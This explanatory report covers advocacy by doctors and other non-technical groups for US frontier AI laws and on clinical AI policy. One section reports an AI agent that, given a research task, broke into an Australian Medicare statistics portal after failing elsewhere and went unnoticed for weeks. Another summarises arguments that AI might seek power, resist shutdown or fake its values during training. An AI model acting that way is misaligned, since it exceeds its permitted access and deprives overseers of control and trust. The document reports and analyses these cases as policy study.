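# How doctors, women's organisations and youth activists have campaigned for AI safety laws

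## What frontier AI laws are and how outside groups can shape them

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. By July 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted one. Since 2023, groups with no technical standing in AI have joined researchers and companies in debating such rules. Doctors have focused on health, women's organisations on online sexual abuse, and youth groups on the future their members will live in. It is fairly easy to tell from the public record which of these groups spoke up, but much harder to tell which had any influence.

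### Which companies, which harms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that set keeps changing, a statute needs a more fixed definition. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the three states use almost the same test: a model counts if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The test uses computing power as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework (an account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks), issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

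California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

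The words "single incident" matter for doctors and women's groups. The definition would almost certainly exclude a chatbot that gave ten thousand people bad medical advice, one at a time, and an image generator that thousands of people used to make sexual pictures of their classmates.

Legislators kept the law narrow on purpose. In its findings, the California legislature wrote that it wanted to track frontier AI development without burdening smaller companies, but conceded that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticized the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). The objection has some force, because revenue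 is better at showing which companies can afford the paperwork than which might build something dangerous.

Unlike a frontier law, a law on one use of AI applies to an act or a product, whatever the size of the underlying model. One example is a law against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Such a law can apply to whoever shares the image, and the offence has an identifiable victim. Other state bills deal with companion chatbots (designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant), mental health treatment or automated decisions, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes. Laws on specific uses are also more numerous than frontier laws. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A campaign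 that reports winning "an AI safety law" may mean either kind, and a group may have done a great deal for a deepfake law but nothing for a frontier one.

### Frames and coalitions

A frame is a campaign's way of describing a problem, which suggests who is harmed and what should be done. The expert group that California's governor convened on frontier AI used a health frame when it compared the secrecy of AI developers with that of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. This frame treats the public as patients who have been denied information, so the natural remedy is disclosure. A campaigner against online abuse might describe an image generator as a tool for humiliating women and girls, which points towards criminal penalties or a ban on the product. A youth activist might say that legislators are leaving problems for today's teenagers to deal with, as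 with climate change, and ask for rules by a fixed date.

Legislators also frame the debate over AI laws. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, compared AI to the "wild, wild West" and said the state should not repeat its hands-off approach to social media, Capitol News Illinois reported.

Groups that frame an issue differently can support the same bill. A coalition is a set of groups with different aims that back the same demand or oppose the same measure. The registered supporters of SB 53 included a council of iron workers, the girls' rights group Rights4Girls, several youth organisations and Anthropic, one of the companies the law would regulate. Their shared support for the bill doesn't show that they agree about AI in general, or even that they worry about the same harms.

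### Where a bill is open to outsiders

Most of what follows describes California's procedure, which is the best documented. According to *The Legislative Process*, a California State Senate guide for citizens, anyone can suggest an idea for a bill, but a legislator has to agree to carry it. The legislature's lawyers then put the idea into legal form.

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and an outside group that develops the bill and pushes for its passage is its "sponsor". (In Congress and in Illinois, "sponsor" means the legislator.) Organisations that share the sponsor's role are co-sponsors, and they formally help to draft, negotiate and promote the bill. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former lobbyist, described the work to the broadcaster KQED as drafting the legislation, writing talking points and lobbying. Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led nonprofit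 Encode at 15, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that co-sponsorship got Encode into many of the negotiations over California's frontier bills. Revanur added that outside groups in other states do not usually get that role.

Bills sponsored by outside groups are more likely to become law. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), a study of California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, found that 40% of the bills introduced had an outside sponsor, compared with more than 60% of those that became law. The link held when the study compared bills that were alike in other recorded respects. Selection may still explain part of it, because experienced lobbies pick bills that can win and legislators who can get them passed, and no dataset records everything that goes into those choices.

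The lists of sponsors are also incomplete. *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a 2015 KQED investigation, found that neither house required legislators to disclose sponsors. An earlier newspaper investigation had found sponsors on 39% of bills in the 2007–2008 session, while KQED found them on 15% in 2013–2014. One legislator's chief of staff said that people in the Capitol had learned from the bad press to name fewer sponsors. Being listed as a sponsor is therefore good evidence that a group had a role in a bill, but not being listed is only weak evidence that it had none.

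Outside groups can next try to shape a bill at committee hearings, their main chance to get it amended in public view. Speaking time is limited. At one hearing that CalMatters transcribed, the chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, allowed two primary witnesses in support of each bill and two in opposition. Since sponsors often take the lead in testifying, most supporting groups will never get one of those places.

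Outside groups can write to the committee considering a bill. Committee staff summarise support and opposition in an analysis of each bill that members rely on, so a letter that arrives before the vote can at least put a group's name in front of them. Research on Congress suggests how this might matter. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the endorsements that members of Congress cite in letters asking colleagues to back a bill. Early on, support from a few well-connected groups worked as a cue for members who knew little about the subject, and helped to attract cosponsors. Later, passage was associated instead with the number of organisations endorsing the bill. If state legislatures work the same way, which the study did not test, a medical association would do better to endorse a bill in its first weeks than to join dozens of other groups on a letter before the final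 vote.

Only legislators may speak in a floor debate, so at this stage outside groups call and meet with individual members. An ordinary California bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. After both houses agree, groups have to persuade the governor, who can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

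Enforcement gets less attention from campaigners than it deserves. In Illinois the attorney general enforces the frontier AI law, and a group that thinks a company has broken it can complain but cannot sue under the act. Revanur said that at the enforcement stage, Encode asks whether the responsible offices have the experts and money they need. California requires its Department of Technology to take outside input each year on whether the definitions in its frontier AI law need updating. The statute mentions academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The list is open-ended, but doctors, women's organisations and youth groups would have to ask to be included.

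Federal preemption means that a national law or measure overrides state laws or bars states from making them. Congress could use it to cancel all three frontier laws at once, whether or not it replaced them with anything as strong.

### Tracing influence

Three levels of involvement are worth keeping apart, because campaigns and their critics both tend to slide from one to the next.

A group was *present* if it took a public position on the bill. This is easy to prove because California's bill analyses list registered supporters and opponents by name. The lists can lag behind the text, however, so a listed supporter may have been supporting an earlier version of the bill. In its analysis of SB 53, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

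Illinois publishes witness slips, short online forms on which any person or organisation can register as a proponent, an opponent or neutral. A guide from the ACLU of Illinois (2026), a civil liberties group, explains how to file one, including the option "Record of Appearance Only", which registers a position without testimony. A large number of slips may show that somebody organised well, but it does not show that legislators read them.

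A group was *consulted* if someone with control over the text sought its views, or negotiated with it, while the text was still open to change. Testimony alone does not establish this. Good evidence would be a listing as sponsor, dated correspondence about a draft, or an account from the bill's author or staff. The group's own account is also evidence, but the group has a reason to impress its donors and members, so a matching account from someone who had control over the text is much stronger.

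A group *changed the text* if words were added to the bill or removed from it because of what the group did. Showing this requires the versions before and after the change, an earlier request from the group that resembles the change, and some reason to think that this request caused the change, since others may have asked for the same thing.

Public documents cover the first two items very well. California prints deleted words in strikeout and new ones in italics. Illinois posts each amendment separately, which helps because a bill there can change its subject entirely. The state's frontier law began in January 2025 as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), a technical correction to an act on predatory lending. Legislators later replaced everything after the enacting clause with AI rules. Anyone counting witness slips on that bill would have to check which text each slip was about.

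The documents contain far less information about who asked for a change. *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* deletes a single sentence, which would have stopped some local governments from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers, but it doesn't identify who wanted the sentence removed. The California committee's staff went further with SB 53 and listed the cuts made "to address opposition concerns", including a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This links the cuts to the bill's opponents, but not to any particular organisation. If a group persuades a bill's author to refuse a deletion, its influence leaves no mark because the text stays the same.

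Counting wins does not solve the problem. CalMatters (2024) ranked interest groups by how often California bills went their way, and a former Democratic lawmaker suggested that progressive groups and unions had done well recently partly because 34 of the 120 legislators were newly elected. If so, much of their success came from voters electing more sympathetic legislators rather than from lobbying.

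Signing a letter in favour of a bill that later passes does little to show that the signer helped to pass it, as a hypothetical case illustrates. Suppose a state society of paediatricians and 58 other organisations sign a letter supporting a frontier AI bill. Senators receive it two days before the floor vote. The bill needs 21 votes and passes 31 to 6, and the governor signs it. The society's newsletter tells members that their voice helped to pass the law.

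The letter proves that the society took part, but not whether it influenced the bill. The committee had approved the bill unanimously a month earlier, and the text did not change after the letter arrived. The doctors' names may have reassured eleven wavering senators whose votes the bill needed, or nobody may have read past the first page. The letter, the vote and the signature would look the same in either case. An email in which the bill's author asked the paediatricians for wording on hospital incidents, followed a week later by an amendment containing that wording, would be stronger evidence of influence.

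## Doctors who warn about advanced AI, from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the journal *BMJ Global Health* published an article calling for a moratorium on developing self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people do. Two of the article's five authors were leaders of a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. In September 2026 a new group, Physicians for AI Safety, began collecting doctors' signatures for a much milder one-sentence statement that proposes no policy. Both efforts borrow from doctors' 1980s campaign against nuclear war.

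### The 2023 paper in BMJ Global Health

In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) distinguish the misuse of narrow AI, built for particular tasks, from the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They acknowledge harms inside medicine, such as an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. But most of their argument concerns the determinants of health, the social, political and economic conditions that make people ill or keep them well. They describe three sets of threats from misuse.

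One set of risks comes from AI's ability to sort and analyse large amounts of personal data, which governments and other powerful actors can use to manipulate voters or watch citizens. The paper cites elections in Kenya in 2013 and 2017, the United States in 2016 and France in 2017. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, refers to the "subversion" of those elections, while the progressive news site Common Dreams more cautiously described attempts to subvert them. How many votes such targeting changed is still disputed. On surveillance, the paper cites China's Social Credit System and at least 75 other countries that were expanding AI surveillance. According to the paper, the damage to health would come through a breakdown of trust, social division and conflict.

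Another set concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack people without human supervision. Manufacturers could mount them on small drones and mass-produce them cheaply, and the authors warned of killing "at an industrial scale".

The remaining set is about work. The authors cited estimates that AI would eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the following decade. They noted that unemployment is associated with heavier drinking and drug use, excess weight, depression and a higher risk of suicide. This topic was the closest to their own field, since epidemiologists have studied unemployment and illness for decades. But most of that research follows people who lost jobs while their neighbours kept theirs, so it may be a poor guide to a society in which few people work. The authors conceded that nobody knows how people would respond to that.

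The doctors made a separate argument about AGI. They said developers were trying to build machines far more intelligent and powerful than people, and that such machines could harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not. AGI would have the means to do so if somebody connected it to the internet, and through it to vehicles, robots and weapons. They also warned that AI research was growing exponentially, so time was running out to make preventive rules. The argument depends mostly on the claim that such machines could harm or subjugate people, which is a matter for computer science more than medicine.

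The paper called for effective regulation and, until that existed, a moratorium "on the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence", as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023). BMJ Group's press release made the demand sound much broader. Its headline referred to a halt to AI research and development, and its first sentence referred to a moratorium on AI research. The paper's moratorium would let a hospital keep buying and improving software that reads X-rays, which the halt in the headline might not allow.

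Federspiel and colleagues also supported banning certain types and applications of AI. They asked the medical community to take up "evidence-based advocacy for safe AI", based on the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. They wanted international agreement to avoid an AI arms race, and they wanted rule-makers to be free from lobbying by companies with a stake in the rules. Little of this was in a form that a legislator could have introduced as a bill.

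David McCoy worked at the United Nations University's global health institute in Kuala Lumpur, Frederik Federspiel at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and Asha Asokan as an independent consultant on human rights and peace. Ruth Mitchell chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. Two of IPPNW's leaders therefore helped write the paper, but that does not make it IPPNW policy. It was published under the names of the five individuals, and BMJ Group classed it as analysis and opinion.

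### The nuclear precedent

Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported that the doctors saw AI as a threat similar to nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet one, founded IPPNW with colleagues in 1980. Their central argument was that doctors could offer no meaningful treatment after a nuclear war, so the only option was to prevent one. One explosion over a large city would leave more people with severe burns than a whole country's specialist beds could hold, and it would kill many of the city's doctors and nurses. The argument was awkward for governments whose civil defence plans assumed that hospitals would cope.

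IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner (GP) who later co-founded Physicians for AI Safety, treats its campaign against nuclear weapons as a model. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage (2025) credits IPPNW with teaching people about the health consequences of nuclear war, pressing for disarmament and working across political divides. Matthew Evangelista, who studies international relations, and Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, think that activists, including doctors, had some influence on the Soviet Union's decision to suspend nuclear tests in 1985.

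If so, how it happened matters for anyone hoping to repeat it. Chazov was a physician to the Soviet leadership and could raise the subject with the people who made the decision. Mikhail Gorbachev also had his own reasons to stop testing, including the cost of the arms race, so it remains uncertain how much difference the doctors made, even in their most celebrated case.

The comparison with AI is sound in some respects. If an AI system killed people on the scale of a nuclear war, treatment afterwards would be just as hopeless, so the case for prevention applies to AI too. Rival countries would also have to restrain themselves together, and doctors have colleagues in all of them.

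The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on evidence. By 1980 doctors had 35 years of records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs were known to work, and doctors could help to answer the open question of what they would do to a modern city. With AGI, doctors have no patients to examine, and the main dispute is whether the dangerous technology will exist and how it would behave.

Nuclear warheads also belonged to governments, whereas the most capable AI models belong mostly to companies, which sell them to hospitals among other customers. Doctors who campaign against the dangers of AI may well use it in their own work, for example to draft letters.

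*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, criticises comparisons between AI and the sudden effects of launching nuclear weapons. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. On that view, doctors should worry less about a single moment of mass casualties and more about a slow failure of the things that health depends on. This fits the 2023 paper's account of surveillance, weapons and unemployment rather well, but it fits the paper's account of AGI less well, because that account concerns a single technology that could threaten everyone.

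### Armitage's case for treating AGI as a health threat

In May 2025, two years after the paper appeared, Armitage complained in an essay for *BJGP Life*, a site linked to the *British Journal of General Practice*, that doctors and public health workers had paid almost no attention to AGI. This was slightly overstated, since Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, had already urged people in global health to help shape the technology, citing existential risks as well as inequality. But if Armitage was even roughly right, the 2023 call for medical advocacy had recruited few advocates.

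Armitage's essay gives more detail on how AGI might do harm, and it distinguishes misuse from misalignment. Misuse means using AGI to hurt others. Armitage imagines attackers altering electronic health records or interfering with patient monitors, terrorists getting help with biological weapons, and false health information so convincing that people stop going for vaccination and screening.

Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what people value. Armitage gives the example of an AGI told to improve maternal health, which might sterilise women by force because women who cannot become pregnant cannot die in childbirth. Another, told to control infectious disease, might put everybody in quarantine. He adds that a system pursuing almost any goal might seek power, resist being switched off or pretend to share human values during training, since each would help it reach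 that goal.

The sterilisation example is probably not the best guide to the danger, though it is easy to grasp. A system intelligent enough to carry out such a plan would surely know that its users did not want it. Whether the system would care is a harder question, and the answer depends on how developers train it. Armitage's point about deception comes closer to addressing that question.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, a 2025 journal article with much of the same text, states what the essay only implies, that mass unemployment caused by AGI would damage health across whole populations, and that harm on that scale is by definition a public health problem. The same reasoning would cover an engineered pandemic or an attack on hospitals.

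Parts of the essay quickly became dated. Armitage wrote that existing AI systems were all narrow, with little or no autonomy. He took his timeline from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. Within weeks of the essay's first anniversary, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had broken into a government health website in Australia. Armitage later used that incident to recruit doctors.

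### One sentence for doctors to sign

Armitage and two others launched Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. Its statement calls for "preventing severe harm from AI" to be "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". Physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students in any country can sign.

Armitage explained the founders' thinking in a recruiting letter, which Deaton (2026) published in *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on a progressive blog in Iowa. The founders kept the statement short so that doctors could sign without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. They wanted to show that many physicians see advanced AI as a threat to public health, and to make it easier for other doctors to say so. Armitage stressed that the statement does not oppose all AI and that many of the founders and signatories use it in their work. The letter does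 not include the number of signatures. It names one signatory, Ira Helfand, a former co-president of IPPNW, so the nuclear campaign has a personal link to this group as well as to the 2023 paper.

The sentence closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit released in May 2023. That statement also uses the phrase "a global priority" and mentions pandemics and nuclear war, but its subject is "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". More than 350 people signed it at first, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Like the later statement, it was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let people who worried about them see how many others did.

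Replacing "extinction" with "severe harm" allows doctors to sign even if they find human extinction far-fetched, as long as they think that AI could do serious damage, such as helping someone to start an epidemic or shut down a hospital network. The new wording also avoids some of the criticism that the older statement attracted, because it can cover harms short of extinction. Popular Science reported critics' complaints about harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and the use of stolen data. A medical-ethics post on a BMJ blog made the related point that misinformation and loss of privacy look inconsequential next to human annihilation.

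The drawback is that a signature reveals less about what a doctor believes. The statement sets no threshold for "severe", whereas California's SB 53 counts only mass casualties or very large property damage from a single incident. One doctor might sign with that sort of event in mind and another with thousands of separate misdiagnoses. A senator reading the list could not tell which doctor had which concern, or whether either wanted audits, a ban on certain systems or a moratorium. The statement can show that some doctors are concerned, but a campaign for a particular bill would have to ask the signatories separately whether they support it.

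Deaton's post wrongly presents the sentence as a joint statement with six prominent physician organisations. Six US medical societies, including the American Medical Association, did issue a joint statement on 1 October 2026, but the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is a separate document about AI in healthcare. Deaton also describes the new group as part of a backlash against US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s remarks on 29 September about AI giving second opinions. Armitage's letter does not mention Kennedy and links the timing to what Australia's prime minister had disclosed five days earlier.

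### What happened to the Australian health portal

According to Armitage's letter, an OpenAI agent got past the security of an Australian government website for health data. It took non-public files and left files of its own on the server. OpenAI noticed only weeks later. Armitage concluded that health infrastructure was "now within reach" of AI systems that their developers cannot reliably control.

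The facts in the letter are largely right. In *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of a briefing in New York on 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), explaining that its models had acted without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

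*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises the fullest timeline, which comes from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November. Somebody at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company did not email the government until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon.

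Albanese's transcript, OpenAI's apology and the tabled documents all date the break-in to June. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the date as 18 July, which is almost certainly an error.

Armitage's letter is less reliable on how serious the breach was. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created "a small test file" on the server, though the letter refers to files in the plural. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", ABC News reported. A doctor who read only the letter might wrongly think the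 agent had broken into a hospital's computers.

But low stakes do not make the behaviour harmless. Marles compared the portal's security to a low fence, and said the government was worried because the agent had climbed it without anybody asking it to. The incident supports Armitage's point about control better than his point about health infrastructure, because an agent with a routine research task found a way round a refusal and its developer took almost two months to notice.

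### Whether doctors know enough to warn

Armitage argues in the 2025 essay that AGI poses enormous threats to public health, and that doctors "accordingly" have credibility when they point out its dangers. But an AI researcher might reasonably ask what a GP knows about AGI, and a threat to public health doesn't by itself give doctors that knowledge. A large asteroid would also be a public health disaster, but GPs aren't qualified to calculate its path.

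The reply does answer a cruder version of the objection, that doctors should stay out of the subject altogether. Public health has never been limited to hazards that doctors have the technical expertise to explain. Doctors campaigned against lead in petrol without expertise in engine design, relying on other people's knowledge of the cause and adding their own knowledge of the harm.

Doctors must rely on other experts' knowledge of AGI, and those experts disagree. Armitage's references on the likelihood of catastrophe include the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, documents from AI companies and the survey of AI researchers. These are sensible sources, but legislators can read them too. However many doctors repeat an estimate of the chance of losing control of AGI, they add no evidence that it is right.

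Doctors have more to offer on what would happen if an AI model helped somebody make a dangerous pathogen. Public health doctors would know how fast intensive care units fill and how much damage a false rumour can do to a vaccination campaign. The frontier laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and epidemiologists could say whether the assumptions about an outbreak in such an assessment are realistic. Some doctors have much more of this expertise than others, and a statement that any medical student can sign does not show which signatories have it.

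Medicine also trains people to ask what a patient loses by going without a treatment. In 2023 the inventor Ray Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter, separate from the doctors' paper, that called for a pause on advanced AI. Common Dreams reported that he cited the technology's benefits for medicine and other fields. The narrow moratorium that Federspiel and colleagues proposed would have left ordinary medical AI alone, which answers only part of this objection. Armitage himself expects that AGI could design and run medical research by itself, so a long delay might cause deaths as well as prevent them. Weighing those outcomes depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and doctors have the least to add on that question.

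### The warnings and the law

California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their frontier AI laws by July 2026, two months before Physicians for AI Safety launched, so the group cannot take credit for any of them.

The 2023 paper was published early enough to influence the three laws, but none of them includes its central demand. They let companies keep developing more capable models, provided that the companies publish how they manage the risks and meet the other duties. SB 53 does cover two of the paper's concerns, AI help with weapons and loss of human control. Many AI researchers shared those concerns, and some of them were much closer to the drafting, so the overlap does not show that the doctors' paper influenced the bill.

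In Australia, the Medicare breach seems to have influenced the doctors' campaign. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reported that it had given the Labor government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Ministers were already responding to the breach when Armitage cited it to doctors. Physicians for AI Safety could still influence the content of any Australian law, but it would need to agree on a policy, which its statement deliberately leaves out.

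## Medical associations on clinical AI and health chatbots

Unlike Physicians for AI Safety, the big medical associations ask legislators for many things, mostly about AI in patient care, such as rules on who may prescribe a drug and who pays when software gets a diagnosis wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest group of US doctors, was especially active in 2026. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023, and 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopted it (cited in Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

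### Who may hold a licence

US law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah made an exception for Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions online. It did so through a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for AI companies with promising technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Doctors reviewed every refill in the first phase, but in July the company expected to automate the whole process soon.

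The head of Utah's medical licensing board learned from the news about the programme that lets software renew prescriptions. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it, because drugs can have side effects or interact with other drugs. Renewing a stable patient's prescription is probably one of the safer jobs to give software, but the appointment it replaces may be the only time in a year when somebody asks whether the patient still needs the drug.

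Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

A resolution put to the AMA in 2026 called for two model bills, which are drafts that state legislators can copy. One would declare that AI cannot substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for the licensing boards, from enabling AI "providers" to obtain independent licences.

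Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates at the AMA's annual meeting in June voted to study the licensing of AI. By November the AMA had a firmer policy, which it announced under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In a press release, the AMA made the same distinction between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine.

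The June delegates also set conditions for any law on autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in care. The AI would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and have auditable data showing that it was safe and effective. A state could easily write the data requirement into law. The requirement for a physician's direction is hard to reconcile with autonomy, because a refill system that waits for a doctor no longer does what Utah wanted it to do.

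Some of the AMA's most detailed proposals concern health insurers, which use AI to help decide whether to pay for treatment. The AMA opposes letting AI replace a physician's review of those decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal, and it wants the tools audited at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Repeat audits are sensible because a tool may change considerably within months of passing one.

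The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The AMA asked it for risk-based oversight of generative AI, meaning stricter checks on products that could do more harm. For example, a program that adjusts insulin doses would face more scrutiny than one that drafts appointment letters. In August the FDA had published a discussion paper that considered assessing such devices in roughly the way medicine assesses doctors, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

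However, the FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, and much of the AI in hospitals and on patients' phones does not.

The World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, has a *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. "Augmented intelligence" is also the AMA's preferred term for AI and implies that the software assists a person.

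### Kennedy's second opinion

On 29 September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a Washington summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). He said that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, and that AI can read it but a doctor with six minutes for the visit cannot.

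Kennedy also gave AI a political role, as a way to free Americans from "medical tyranny" and from officials who told them to trust the experts, according to Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that Kennedy did not understand the technology. Emanuel said AI draws together the medical literature, so patients who use it are getting medical expertise. Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel had described only one narrow use, and that AI would help people understand their own health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

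Emanuel is surely right that a chatbot trained on medical journals is a poor way to avoid relying on medical experts. But this doesn't answer Kennedy's point about time. A patient whose doctor missed a test result on page 600 benefits from software that finds it, even though all the software's information about the result came from doctors.

Six physician societies responded in a joint statement, which Littrell dates to 30 September and the American College of Physicians to 1 October. The signatories were the AMA and the national societies of family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists and surgeons. Without naming anyone, they objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than doctors, or that patients cannot trust doctors who decide without it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", and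 added that doctors ask questions, see patients in context, exercise judgement and take responsibility for the care they give.

Doctors disagreed, though. Emanuel, Kennedy's critic, had gone further than Kennedy in some ways a few weeks earlier. In an August opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, he and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expected AI alone to do better at such tasks than doctors working with or without it.

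John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. This is a risky argument for a doctor to make, because most patients go to a doctor largely to find out what is wrong with them. If that task isn't medicine, the AMA has less reason to object when software takes it over. Littrell recounts a better reply from Whyte, that some of the studies behind the *JAMA* piece were simulations.

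### What simulated patients can show

On 22 October 2026, three weeks after the societies' statement, Microsoft published a study of this kind in the journal *Science*. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

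The study was a harder test than a multiple-choice exam, where someone has already decided which facts matter. It also bears directly on the societies' statement, which cited asking questions as something doctors bring to care. The AI had to choose its own questions and still came out far ahead.

The result on the very hard cases is less useful for policy than the result on typical emergency cases. A generalist would usually call in a specialist for such a hard case, so 36% probably understates what a hospital would achieve. This objection is weaker for the typical cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points.

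Simulation has limits that more cases would not fix. A simulated patient's history comes from a file, but real patients forget which pills they take, don't mention their drinking or describe chest pain as indigestion. A doctor in the room may also notice that a patient looks grey.

The results of a test also depend on which patients it includes. Suppose that a thousand people come to an emergency department with a headache and five have bleeding in the brain. Testing the AI only on cases like those five would show how often it finds the bleed, but not how many of the other 995 people it would send for unnecessary scans. Patients also care about whether they get better, and a correct diagnosis is only a step towards that.

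A trial that randomly assigned real patients to different kinds of care could measure that, and could also include doctors who use AI. Microsoft compared its system with doctors who had reference materials, so its figures don't show whether doctors using AI do better than either doctors or AI alone. The AMA assumes in its policies that they do, while Emanuel and Khosla expect that they don't.

The study therefore supports part of what Kennedy said. An AI second opinion looks well worth having on a difficult diagnosis. But the study tested generalists on simulated cases, so it cannot establish his much broader remark about every doctor in the country.

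### Who pays for the software's mistakes

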